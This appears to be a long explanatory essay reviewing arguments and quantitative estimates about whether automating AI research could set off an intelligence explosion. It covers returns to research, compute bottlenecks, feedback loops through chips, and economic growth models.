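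The gap between humans and chimpanzees may also come mostly from a single change. Once people could speak and write, knowledge accumulated from one generation to the next, and later gains in intelligence cannot repeat that first step. Yudkowsky replies that most of the benefit may be yet to come, because people still cannot copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as AI systems might. But he acknowledges that the first small step towards sharing knowledge might have brought most of the gain.

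### Thorstad's reasons for doubt

Thorstad argues against a strong version of the singularity hypothesis, in which the growth of machine intelligence keeps accelerating until machines are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One reason for doubt is that such a claim needs extraordinary evidence. World population seemed to be growing hyperbolically for a time, but then its growth slowed. It is fair to demand strong evidence from anyone who predicts growth over many orders of magnitude, but this demand is less of a problem for someone who predicts that AI progress will accelerate for a few doublings and then slow down.

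Another reason more intelligent machines may not be proportionally better researchers is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. Replacing human researchers with AI does not remove this difficulty, because it comes from the research problems themselves. However, better researchers still find more of the ideas that remain, and in the labour models growth can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find.

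Thorstad also expects bottlenecks and physical limits. Transistors are already only about ten times as wide as an atom, and chip factories cost billions of dollars. The best reply is that an explosion could be driven by software alone, a possibility Eth and Davidson examine, and so need no new factories. But Thorstad suspects that some algorithms are already close to the best possible.

The objection most relevant to proportionality is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

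Part of this pattern comes from the scales. Chess ratings, for example, are logarithmic. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency could lead to linear growth in AI capabilities, exponential growth, or anything in between. None of these measures shows how much better a machine becomes at AI research.

Thorstad also criticises *Superintelligence*, a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom says that intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimisation power" (the quality-adjusted effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving it). Some of his reasons to expect low recalcitrance are plausible but limited. For instance, an AI could learn from the whole Library of Congress, but Thorstad notes that people already have that knowledge and have made only limited progress with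 it. Other reasons, such as the possibility that one clever software insight produces superintelligence, seem to Thorstad to restate the hope of an explosion without giving evidence for it.

Bostrom also argues from history. If machines have doubled in ability every 18 months under roughly constant research effort, then each unit of effort must have produced improvement in proportion to their ability. If the machines themselves start to supply effort in proportion to their ability, the rate of improvement becomes proportional to the square of ability (p = 2), and growth heads for a singularity. Thorstad replies that research effort on chips rose steeply, and that transistor counts do not measure intelligence.

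The rise in research effort matters less here than Thorstad suggests. With the β of 0.2 that Bloom and colleagues' figures imply for chips, p falls only from 2 to 1.8. The relation between transistor count and intelligence matters much more. On the same figures, growth accelerates only if each doubling of the transistor count raises machines' research productivity by more than 15 per cent, which is much less than the doubling of ability Bostrom assumes. But if each doubling of transistors added only a fixed amount of ability, the percentage gain would eventually fall below 15, and growth would slow.

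### Chollet on environment and friction

François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, made a different objection in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. According to the summary reproduced in Crivello's *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet denies that general intelligence exists. He sees the brain as one part of a system that includes the body, the environment, other people and their culture. At present the environment limits our intelligence more than the brain does, so a better brain alone might not do much better research.

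Chollet cited a theorem that no problem-solving method beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. In *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017), Yudkowsky points out that the real world contains only some of those problems and is full of regularities, which some minds can exploit across many more situations than others. For example, people can walk on the Moon and octopuses cannot, although neither evolved there.

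The same reply uses Go to question how much a mind depends on its culture. Human players learn from one another and from a vast record of games. AlphaGo Zero started with none of those games and became much better than any human after playing against itself for three days. This is a strong counterexample, but Go has exact rules and a clear winner, so the program could generate all the experience it needed. Chollet's objection is more convincing for research that needs slow or ambiguous feedback from the outside world.

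Chollet accepts that systems can improve themselves. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he says they typically don't explode because improving one part makes another part the bottleneck. Mind Matters (2018) reports that he expects intelligence to keep growing at a linear pace, as in other sciences. But bottlenecks alone do not imply linear growth, because their effect depends on how quickly researchers can deal with each new one.

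Yudkowsky's comparison with the reactor is a good reply to the argument from friction. An intelligent system can look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, whereas uranium bricks will not push an absorbing rod back out. This works only if the system is good at the kind of work that has become the bottleneck.

Both critics can therefore accept much of Chalmers's argument. Thorstad even grants, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. The critics still dispute the amplification premise, particularly whether design ability keeps rising in proportion to intelligence over many generations. The answer may also differ from one ability to another.

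### Narrow and broad capabilities

Chalmers considered whether an explosion in one ability, such as programming, would spread to others, such as doing science or making peace. For it to spread fully to another ability, a large enough gain in programming would have to produce any given gain in that ability. He suspected that enough abilities were linked in this way to make an explosion interesting.

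Cunningham and colleagues draw a similar distinction for AI companies between narrow capabilities, which help improve AI algorithms, and broad capabilities, which raise output in the wider economy. Better algorithms can improve both, but only narrow capabilities feed back into algorithmic progress, so whether that progress accelerates depends only on them. Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they gain from each further algorithmic improvement.

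Suppose that p is 1.2 for algorithmic efficiency, so its growth accelerates. At first, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency also raises broad capability by 1 per cent, but this effect shrinks by 19 per cent each time efficiency doubles. By the time efficiency has risen a thousandfold, its growth rate has quadrupled, but broad capability has risen only 18-fold and its growth rate has halved. However much efficiency rises, broad capability never exceeds 28 times its original level, so Chalmers's condition for the explosion to spread is not met.

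This could happen if AI improves fastest at research with easily checked results. A computer can verify a formal proof or measure how fast a program runs, so an AI can make many attempts and keep whatever works. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI results includes a formalised proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about the limits of quantum computers, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. It is much harder to check whether a laboratory chose the right research programme, because the results may take years and experts may still disagree about them.

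Cunningham and colleagues therefore think narrow capabilities are more likely than broad ones to accelerate in the near term. AI might solve old puzzles in mathematics while making slow progress in messier fields. They suggest that a shortage of suitable data could hold back broad capabilities, and that AI might remain weak at research "taste", the judgement of which ideas are worth pursuing. But ease of checking cannot explain every weakness. Recent models have generally beaten people at optimisation problems but failed most complex debugging problems, even though debugging tests also give a definite pass or fail.

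AI research includes both checkable work and work that requires judgement. Researchers can measure whether a change makes training cheaper, but they need judgement to decide which abilities to train for and to predict which results from small experiments will hold in a large model. If progress in algorithms depends heavily on such judgement, an AI that lacks it will be slower to improve itself as well as to make progress in other fields. Narrow capabilities can keep accelerating without broad ones only if checkable work is enough to keep improving the algorithms.

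Some evidence suggests that capabilities would keep pace with algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues looked at the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many AI tests. Over many orders of magnitude, the index has risen by about the same amount each time training compute has multiplied by a given factor. If better algorithms work like additional computing power, their effect on capabilities should not shrink either. However, the index can include only tasks that can be scored, so it may be a poor measure of research judgement.

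An AI with mostly narrow abilities could also discover an algorithm that gives its successors broader ones. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a system that learns from much less data and keeps learning while people use it. As Chalmers noted, a designer can create a system with an ability the designer lacks. The programmers behind AlphaGo Zero did not need to be Go champions, but they could tell exactly which games it had won, and research judgement has no equally clear score.

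## Diminishing returns and computing power in AI research

If AI systems did all AI research on a fixed stock of computers, progress would accelerate only if r, the returns to research, were above 1. Researchers have estimated r for several kinds of software from past human progress, and most estimates fall between 0.8 and 2. It is less clear whether extra AI researchers would achieve much without extra computing power for their experiments.

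### Estimates from past progress

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of a program's efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. This works when both have grown steadily for a long time, but Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) show in *Estimating Idea Production* that it can otherwise be very inaccurate. Their best data come from Stockfish, an open-source chess program. They expressed its gains in playing strength as savings in computing power, and measured research effort by the number of tests its developers ran each day. Efficiency grew by 55 per cent a year and testing by 23 per cent, so simple division gives an r of 2.4. But when they fitted Jones's equation to the whole record, allowing for random fluctuations and a sudden jump in 2020 when Stockfish adopted a neural network, the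 estimate fell to 0.83. The standard error was 0.15, so the true value could still be slightly above 1.

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress, which they combined with broad prior assumptions. They measured research effort by counting the people who published papers on the subject.

| Software | Time for efficiency to double | Estimate of r | 90% interval |
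|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 6.3 years | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Image recognition | 9 months | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) | 11 months | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Logic solvers (checking whether a set of true-or-false conditions can all hold) | 2 years | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

A fast-moving field doesn't necessarily have a high r. Linear programming takes eight times as long as image recognition to double its efficiency, but its r is not much lower, because far fewer new people joined the field each year.

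Only the interval for logic solvers lies entirely above 1, and it is based on the weakest data. The two-year doubling time comes from combining the usual pace of Moore's law with a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had contributed at least as much as better hardware.

All these estimates depend on having the right measure of research effort. There is fairly good evidence that testing influenced Stockfish's progress, although a test is more like an experiment than an hour of a researcher's time. For the American economy, Erdil and colleagues could not rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues had measured it, had no effect on productivity.

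The choice of fields may also make software look more promising than it is, since people tend to measure progress in fields that have made some. Eth and Davidson cite a survey of algorithms of all kinds, which found that nearly half of the algorithm families had gained essentially no efficiency on very large problems over several decades.

Language models matter most here because they are the most likely basis for automated researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimate of 1.9 for language models, with a range of 1.1 to 3.2, and Eth and Davidson's range of 1 to 4 for AI software.

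Tadepalli's own estimate, published in late October 2026, is 1.07. Most earlier work measured the computing power needed to train a model, but the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the computing power needed to run a model. Tadepalli relies mainly on how quickly the cost of reaching a fixed score on a science test with openly available models has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Combined with three estimates from training, this suggests that efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year, while the staff of leading AI companies grew about 2.4-fold. The interval around the estimate runs from 0.45 to 2.52, so the data are compatible with both strong acceleration and a rapid slowdown.

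### Counting better models as more researchers

When better software halves the cost of training, a company can make the same model for half the price or spend the same amount on a better one. The labour model includes the number of researchers but not their quality. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden, accounts for quality by converting it into an equivalent number of researchers. An improvement counts as one doubling of software if it speeds up AI research as much as doubling the number of AI researchers would.

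This conversion raises r considerably. Davidson and Houlden begin with the figure of 1.4 for image recognition and make five adjustments.

| Adjustment | Resulting r |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate for image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Companies also improve models after the main training, for instance by teaching them to reason at length | 4 |
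| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger computers to design algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Improvements become harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment has the largest upward effect. Suppose a company doubles its training efficiency and uses the gain to train a model with twice the effective computing power. Small machine-learning experiments suggest that the better model is worth about 1.7 doublings in the number of researchers, while studies of how productivity varies between people suggest 2.5. Davidson and Houlden choose 2. If they had used 1.7 and left the other steps alone, their final estimate would have been about 1.0, which is the threshold. With 2.5, it would have been about 1.5.

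They estimate that r plausibly lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a probability of about 60 per cent that it is above 1. These figures seem to fairly reflect how little is known, since the adjustments change the estimate by much more than the final estimate differs from 1.

The conversion also assumes that enough weaker researchers can always match a better one, which Yudkowsky disputed with the example of chimpanzees. Tadepalli shares this doubt and allows the trade-off only within a task. If an AI system can already write a certain kind of code, writing it better counts as greater efficiency. Gaining a new kind of task counts separately, as an increase in the share of research that AI can do.

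### Researchers and computers grew together

In the years for which we have data on modern AI, companies hired more researchers and bought far more computing power at the same time. We therefore cannot tell from their progress alone how much the researchers would have achieved with a fixed stock of computers, and the theory of a software-driven explosion depends on an estimate of that.

Ho and Whitfill illustrated the problem in 2025 with figures for OpenAI. Its staff had been growing about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold, while the efficiency of training language models improved about threefold. These rates equal 1.2 doublings a year for staff, 1.9 for spending on computing power and 1.6 for efficiency. If the growth in staff produced all of the efficiency gains, r is about 1.3.

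Now suppose that computing power accounts for two thirds of research effort and labour for one third. Total effort would then have doubled about 1.7 times a year, and r for the two inputs together would be slightly below 1. But if only labour grows, each doubling of labour adds a third of a doubling to total effort, so the value of r that matters for a software-driven explosion is about 0.3.

Ho and Whitfill based the two-thirds weight on the share of research budgets that companies spend on computing power. A company that spends its money well will divide it between labour and computing power so that an extra dollar would be equally useful on either, so the budget shares should reflect how much each input contributes. With the same growth rates, labour alone would give an r above 1 only if computing power's weight were below about 16 per cent.

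AI researchers seem to think computing power matters less than the budgets suggest. Davidson and Houlden cite interviews by the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*, in which researchers guessed that their progress would be 40 per cent slower with a tenth of the computing power. A weight of two thirds implies that it would be almost 80 per cent slower, assuming that λ is 1. Their guess corresponds to a weight of about 22 per cent, which gives an r of 0.9.

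The estimates of 0.3 and 0.9 leave out the gains in capability that Davidson and Houlden count, which nearly triple r. Including them raises the budget-based estimate to about 0.9 and the interview-based one to 2.6. However, Davidson and Houlden reduce r by only a quarter to allow for fixed computing power. They reason that the most important experiments are about as large as training a leading model, and that companies could never run many more of these as computing power grew, because the leading models grew too. If they had cut r by two-thirds instead, their final estimate would have been about 0.5.

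Figures from one company also leave out research that it uses but that was done elsewhere. OpenAI has used many ideas from universities, where staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly. Including universities would lower the estimated growth of research effort, and so raise the estimate of r. Counts of papers in one field have the same problem. For instance, modern language models use residual connections, which pass information past layers of a network. These came from work on images, which a count of papers on language would leave out.

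### Whether labour can replace experiments

The calculations with fixed weights use the Cobb-Douglas form, in which the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power is 1. If the elasticity is below 1, computing power becomes a bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that a software-driven explosion would then require β to be negative, in which case even a fixed team of people would make progress at an increasing rate. They consider this fairly implausible, so the argument depends mostly on the elasticity.

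The disagreement is about what researchers could do with a fixed computing budget. Better researchers might design experiments more carefully, reject bad ideas before testing them, and learn from small experiments what used to require large ones. Sceptics reply that researchers would still eventually have to test an idea on a large model, however carefully they had thought it through.

Whitfill and Wu tried to determine how well computing power can substitute for researchers, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. If the two are good substitutes, the companies should have sharply increased computing power per employee. That ratio should hardly have changed if each researcher needs a fixed amount.

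In the first version of the model, research depends on the raw amount of computing power, and the estimated elasticity is 2.58. At that value, labour could replace computing power quite easily, and r would decide whether progress accelerates. In the second version, research depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. These models have grown so fast that each such experiment has become more expensive, even though each calculation has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

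The data are too weak to choose between the two answers. They consist of only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages are guesses from job advertisements and similar sources. Most seriously, Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always one third of the computing power used for training, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024.

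If that ratio was constant, so was the number of large experiments each company could run. The second version is supposed to measure the relationship between two inputs, but it therefore assumes the history of one of them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research and development computing power in 2024 for experiments and only 10 per cent for the final training of models. A different ratio would not affect the result if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

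The first version's result also depends on how the price of computing power is calculated. When Whitfill and Wu calculated it another way, the elasticity fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

Improvements in AI software could ease the shortage of experiments. Eth and Davidson point out that past improvements in algorithms reduced the computing power each experiment needed. If efficiency doubles, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. But it can't run more experiments at the full size of its largest models, because those models use the better algorithms too. More efficient software therefore helps only to the extent that researchers can learn what they need from smaller models.

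Whitfill and Wu's second version can allow for this. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the full size, they can run a thousand times as many. A fixed advantage like this affects how fast progress is, but not whether it accelerates. But if AI researchers kept getting better at learning from small experiments, the number of useful experiments would grow without any new computers. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026) concludes that the evidence on computing power is mixed, and that nobody knows whether experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest models.

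### Gains that depend on scale

Even if labour can keep producing better algorithms, some of them may be of little use without larger computers. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations, and extrapolated the results to the size of the largest models. They could account for an efficiency gain of about 6,900-fold between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli's breakdown, innovations that help more at larger scales contributed a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 from innovations that help equally at every scale.

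Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes helped large models much more than small ones. One was the move from LSTM networks, which process text one word at a time, to the transformer, which processes many words at once. Another was a better rule, known as Chinchilla, for dividing computing power between a larger model and more training data. They conclude that a limit on computing power could make such improvements both harder to discover and less useful.

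By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier statistical analysis of published models, found that innovations had hardly changed the rate at which performance improves with scale. The retraining experiments are more direct evidence, because they change one thing at a time, but they still depend on extrapolation.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate what is at stake with two formulas. Let T be the computing power used for training and A the quality of the algorithms. The usual assumption is that

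capability = A × T

so that a doubling of A is always worth as much as a doubling of T. In an extreme version of the finding by Gundlach and colleagues,

capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) is the smaller of the two numbers. Suppose that T is 100 and A is 10. Both formulas give a capability of 1,000. If AI researchers raise A to 100, both give 10,000. If they then raise A to 1,000, the first formula gives 100,000 but the second still gives 10,000, because the company lacks the computing power to take advantage of the better algorithms. If T then doubles to 200, the second formula gives 40,000.

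The two formulas are identical as long as A stays below T. If companies have always expanded their computers quickly enough, the historical record would look the same under both, and researchers would discover the difference only after computing power stopped growing. Under the second formula, a software-driven explosion could begin normally and then stop at a level that depends on the size of the computers.

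A good reply, which Cunningham and colleagues also give, is that algorithms may have suited large scales because companies were building larger computers. Researchers had little reason to look for an algorithm that no existing computer could run, or to spend years perfecting methods for a scale that would soon be obsolete. If computing power stopped growing, researchers could concentrate on getting more out of the computers they had.

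This makes it wrong to treat the 2.6-fold gain as a forecast. Combined with Tadepalli's figure for staff growth, it would imply an r of only about 0.1. But a company with a fixed stock of very large computers could still benefit from new algorithms that work best at that scale. Davidson and Houlden roughly allow for this by reducing r from 3 to 1.7. They base the reduction on image recognition, where efficiency doubled every 9 months by one measure but every 16 months when OpenAI measured it at a fixed level of performance. For language models, the right reduction could be considerably larger or smaller.

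### Data as a limit

Some of what counts as better software is better training data. Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument by Beren Millidge that this is true of most algorithmic progress. Companies have learned to filter the text they collect from the internet, and they spend heavily on examples and practice problems for the later stages of training. If people have to supply that material, more AI labour alone will not keep progress going.

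Companies can probably benefit from filtering their data only once, since duplicated text, for example, doesn't need to be removed again. The practice problems are more promising, because AI systems could design many of them. The research would then produce its own good data, so data would not limit the feedback loop in the way a fixed supply of human writing might. This is easiest for subjects such as programming, where a computer can check the answers.

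Cunningham and colleagues report that Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues argue that most algorithmic progress has made each piece of data more useful. This suggests that a shortage of data will not hold AI back. People are also evidence that learning can require far less data than today's models use. Davidson and Houlden estimate that a human brain has about 100,000 connections for each piece of experience it can learn from in thirty years. Human learning shows that such efficiency is possible, but AI researchers might not find an algorithm for it soon.

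### How large an explosion could be

Davidson and Houlden used their estimate of r to forecast the size of a software-driven explosion. They imagine a company replacing each of its human researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour rises 900-fold, but they expect software progress to become only about 8 times as fast (with a range of 2 to 32), because the systems would duplicate some of one another's work and have to share the same computing power for experiments.

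In their model, r then falls steadily until software reaches its limits, which Davidson and Houlden think are between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude away. They guess that training the first AI able to do all the research will take about 10,000 times as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime of learning. They think AI could eventually learn between 10,000 and 10 billion times as efficiently as a brain does. They call this a massive remaining uncertainty, and it is hard to see what evidence could narrow it much at present.

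In 57 per cent of the simulations, at least three years of AI progress take place in one year, and in 18 per cent at least ten years do. A year of progress here means a roughly tenfold increase in effective computing power, which is what growth in computing power and better software together have recently achieved each year. Three years of progress is therefore about a thousandfold increase, which in the simulations comes entirely from software.

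The initial eightfold jump contributes much more to this speed than the self-sustaining acceleration that follows. With r at its central value of 1.2, each doubling at first takes only about 3 per cent less time than the one before, because Davidson and Houlden also assume that adding parallel labour has little effect. Once software has covered a sixth of the distance to its limits, r falls below 1 and progress begins to slow. The simulations generally produce ten years of progress in one only when r is high and the limits are very distant.

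The forecast also uses the Cobb-Douglas form for labour and computing power. If the true elasticity is well below 1, the initial jump might be smaller and later progress would slow sooner. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that their exact numbers shouldn't be trusted, but think it unlikely that AI progress could become 30 times as fast for a whole year without a completely new approach to AI.

Tadepalli is similarly uncertain, using a model in which AI gradually takes over research. An explosion requires efficiency to grow fast enough and AI to take over the remaining human tasks fast enough. To measure how fast AI is taking over tasks, Tadepalli uses tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of task that AI completes half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. This length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023.

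Based on how METR's tasks vary in length, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. Excluding the part of the trend that comes from additional computing power, the human share of the work is shrinking more than three times as fast as an explosion requires. These estimates could be too optimistic if the remaining work in AI research is harder to specify than METR's tasks.

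Efficiency is therefore the more likely obstacle. Both conditions hold in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. An explosion occurs in none of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, but in 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as a probability. The model leaves out computing power for experiments, which makes an explosion look easier. It may also make an explosion look harder, because AI never does all the research in it and better-than-human judgement about what to research counts only as an efficiency gain.

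### Experiments that could settle the matter

More analysis of the same historical data is unlikely to resolve these disagreements. Ho and Whitfill proposed randomly assigning computing budgets to groups of researchers and comparing how much each group improves its algorithms. If groups with a tenth of the computing power made almost as much progress, the shortage of experiments would look much less serious. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure the elasticity.

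A more useful experiment still would give several groups the same computing power but different amounts of AI labour. This would show directly how progress responds when only labour grows. The amounts would have to differ widely, because a trial with ten times as much labour could miss a bottleneck that appears only with a thousand times as much.

Researchers could also train models with old algorithms on new data, and with new algorithms on old data, to see how much of the recent progress came from algorithms and how much from data. They could take algorithms that AI systems discovered in small experiments and test them on a series of larger models. If the algorithms ranked the same at every size, small experiments would be a good substitute for large ones. The most informative of these tests would need as much computing power as training a leading model, so only a few companies could afford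 to run them.

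## Feedback through chips, robots and the wider economy

A company with a fixed stock of computers can get more AI research labour only by improving its software. If AI also designs better chips and machines build more of them, computing power grows, which adds research labour and allows more experiments. Progress can then accelerate with a smaller contribution from software, because feedback loops that would each fade on their own can reinforce one another.

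### Software, chip design and chip production

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes three feedback loops in AI development. In the software loop, AI improves training methods, data and other parts of AI systems that don't depend on hardware. In the chip-technology loop, AI takes over research and design at companies such as Nvidia (chip design), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and ASML (chipmaking equipment). In the chip-production loop, AI and robots build and run the factories and mine the raw materials.

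| Loop | Main delay in each round | Chance that it sustains acceleration alone | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Training a new model, about three months | 50% | 12 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Adapting factories and making a stock of new chips, many months | 65% | 6 orders of magnitude |
| Chip production | Building new factories, years | 80% | 5 orders of magnitude, using energy available on Earth |

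The percentages are rough guesses. They apply only if AI has fully automated the work in each loop, and they leave out human obstacles such as regulation.

To estimate r for chips, Davidson and colleagues start with a value of about 5, meaning that the computing power a dollar buys has doubled about five times for each doubling of research inputs. They assume that human thinking makes up 60 per cent of those inputs, which reduces r to 3. They then double it to 6 because better chips also let companies train more capable models. Finally, they lower r to about 4 because improvements are getting harder to find, and somewhat further because some experts think current chip technology is near its limits.

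The argument about chip production is simpler. Twice as many robots can build twice as many robots, which gives an r of 1, and any improvement the robots make to their own design raises it further. Scarce raw materials could lower r, although innovation has more than made up for scarcity so far. The argument is reasonable, but there is no data on self-reproducing factories from which to measure r, so the highest of the three percentages has the least direct evidence.

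When the loops run together, their values of r add up. Suppose r is 0.67 for software and 0.5 for chips, too low for either loop to sustain acceleration alone. If research labour doubles in both fields, software eventually becomes 1.59 times as efficient and chips 1.41 times. Each chip the company buys can then do 2.24 times as much research as before. Doubling the labour has more than doubled the labour available for the next round, so progress speeds up.

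Davidson and colleagues therefore put the chance of acceleration at 75 per cent for software and chip technology combined, and at 90 per cent for all three loops. If the loops were independent, the chance that at least one could sustain acceleration alone would be higher, at 83 per cent for the first two and 97 per cent for all three, even before counting cases in which loops could sustain it only together. But the loops share some possible weaknesses. For instance, if extra computing power doesn't make AI much better at research, both chip loops would be weaker.

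Forethought expects AI to automate software research first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies can collect data on how their own staff do it. Chip research depends more on physical experiments and on specialised knowledge that researchers pass on in person. Chip production also needs advanced robots, which have been slow to improve.

The result could be a gradual explosion, in which feedback from software and chip design is too weak to accelerate progress, which speeds up only as robots expand chip production. Alternatively, software could improve rapidly but slow after about a thousandfold gain, with faster hardware growth following years later. Or software might improve a millionfold or more within months and then help shorten the delays in making chips. Forethought considers all three fairly plausible and thinks people have paid too little attention to the first two,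 in which highly superhuman AI arrives only after a long industrial expansion.

### Output, machines and research

The wider economy adds another feedback loop. Output pays for more machines, the machines do research, and the research raises output. Human labour does not form such a loop today because higher output no longer leads to a larger population.

To see how strong this loop is, suppose that the number of people is fixed and that total output is

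Y = A × K^α

Here A is the general level of technology, K is the stock of machines and other capital, and α is capital's share of production. If labour receives 60 per cent of income, α is 0.4. The economy reinvests a constant share of output, Y, so K eventually grows in proportion to Y. When A doubles, output first doubles, and the richer economy then buys more machines, which raise output further, eventually to 3.2 times its original level.

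Suppose that machines do all the research but people keep their present share of production. If research continues to receive the same share of output, it gets 3.2 times as many machines each time technology doubles. But with the economy-wide β of 3.1, it needs 8.6 times as many to keep technology growing at the same rate. Research's share of output would have to grow 2.7-fold with every doubling, which cannot continue for long, so even fully automated research would not sustain this loop by itself.

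Trammell and Korinek derive the general condition. If a 1 per cent increase in machines raises research effort by m per cent, growth accelerates when

m / (1 − α) > β

With m at 1 and β at 3.1, α has to exceed 0.68. If α starts at 0.4, machines would have to take over about 46 per cent of the production tasks that people do now, in addition to all research. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, reach the same threshold and consider it easy to meet once AI can do most human work, since doubling every physical input should roughly double output.

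Machines that replace workers could also make the economy grow very fast without any technological progress. Erdil and Besiroglu call growth explosive if world output rises by more than 30 per cent in a year. Such growth need not accelerate or involve a singularity. They estimate that computing power equivalent to a human brain's cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. If AI software used that power as well as a brain does, an economy that saved a fifth of its output could expand its artificial workforce and other capital fast enough to grow by 30 per cent a year.

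The estimate depends heavily on how much computation a brain performs. If the true figure were ten times as high, each artificial worker would cost $150,000, and the economy would have to save all its output to grow that fast. But the price of computing power was halving about every two and a half years. The estimate also leaves out robot bodies, so it is more convincing for office work than for construction or care.

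### One condition for all the loops

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson and colleagues combine links between technologies with the feedback loop through economic output. An example with just two technologies shows why such links can offset diminishing returns.

Suppose that better chips help only software research and better software helps only chip design. A 1 per cent improvement in either provides 1 per cent more research for the other. Let β be 1.5 for software and 0.5 for chips, with λ at 1. If chips improve by 1 per cent, software can improve by 0.67 per cent before its growth rate falls back to where it was. That provides 0.67 per cent more chip research, enough for chips to improve by 1.33 per cent. This is more than the initial 1 per cent, so growth accelerates.

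In this example, returns diminish steeply in software, but they diminish slowly enough in chips to more than make up for it. Growth speeds up only if the product of the two values of β is below 1, and here it is 0.75. If both values were 1.5, the original 1 per cent gain would return only 0.44 per cent, and growth would slow down.

For an economy with software, chips, other technology and the production of goods, growth is explosive, in the sense that it heads for a finite-time singularity, if

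f_S/β_S + f_H/β_H + f_A/(s × β_A) + f_Y > 1

- *f_S, f_H and f_A* are the shares of human work that AI has taken over in software research, chip research and all other research.
- *f_Y* is the share it has taken over in producing goods and services.
- *β_S, β_H and β_A* measure how quickly improvements get harder to find in software, chips and other technology.
- *s* is labour's share of income before automation.

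The left-hand side measures how much additional AI labour a 1 per cent increase eventually produces. AI labour depends on the number of chips, their quality and the efficiency of the software that runs on them. If AI does 10 per cent of software research, 1 per cent more AI labour adds 0.1 per cent to research effort, which improves software by 0.1/β_S per cent. The same calculation applies to chips.

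Better general technology and more production raise output, which pays for more chips. Dividing by s in the third term accounts for the ordinary capital that the extra output also buys. The same effect applies to production, but it cancels out because AI replaces only labour's share of production.

This example sets β to 1 for software, 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for other research, and s to 0.6. If AI does a tenth of the work everywhere, the four terms are 0.10, 0.50, 0.05 and 0.10. They add up to 0.75, so growth does not explode. The table shows how much AI has to automate for the sum to reach 1.

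| Where AI takes over work | Share it has to take over |
|---|---|
| Everywhere equally | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 17% |
| Chip research only | 20% |
| Other research and production, but not software or chips | 65% |
| Software research only | 100% |

The thresholds are low mostly because of chip research. Automating a given share of it adds five times as much to the sum as automating the same share of software research or production. Other research adds about half as much as software research, even though it covers most of science and engineering, because its improvements become harder to find so quickly.

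Growth rises well before the economy reaches the threshold for a singularity. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues calculate that automating 8 per cent of tasks is enough to double the economy's long-run growth rate. They also warn that an economy just above the threshold might take many decades to approach its singularity.

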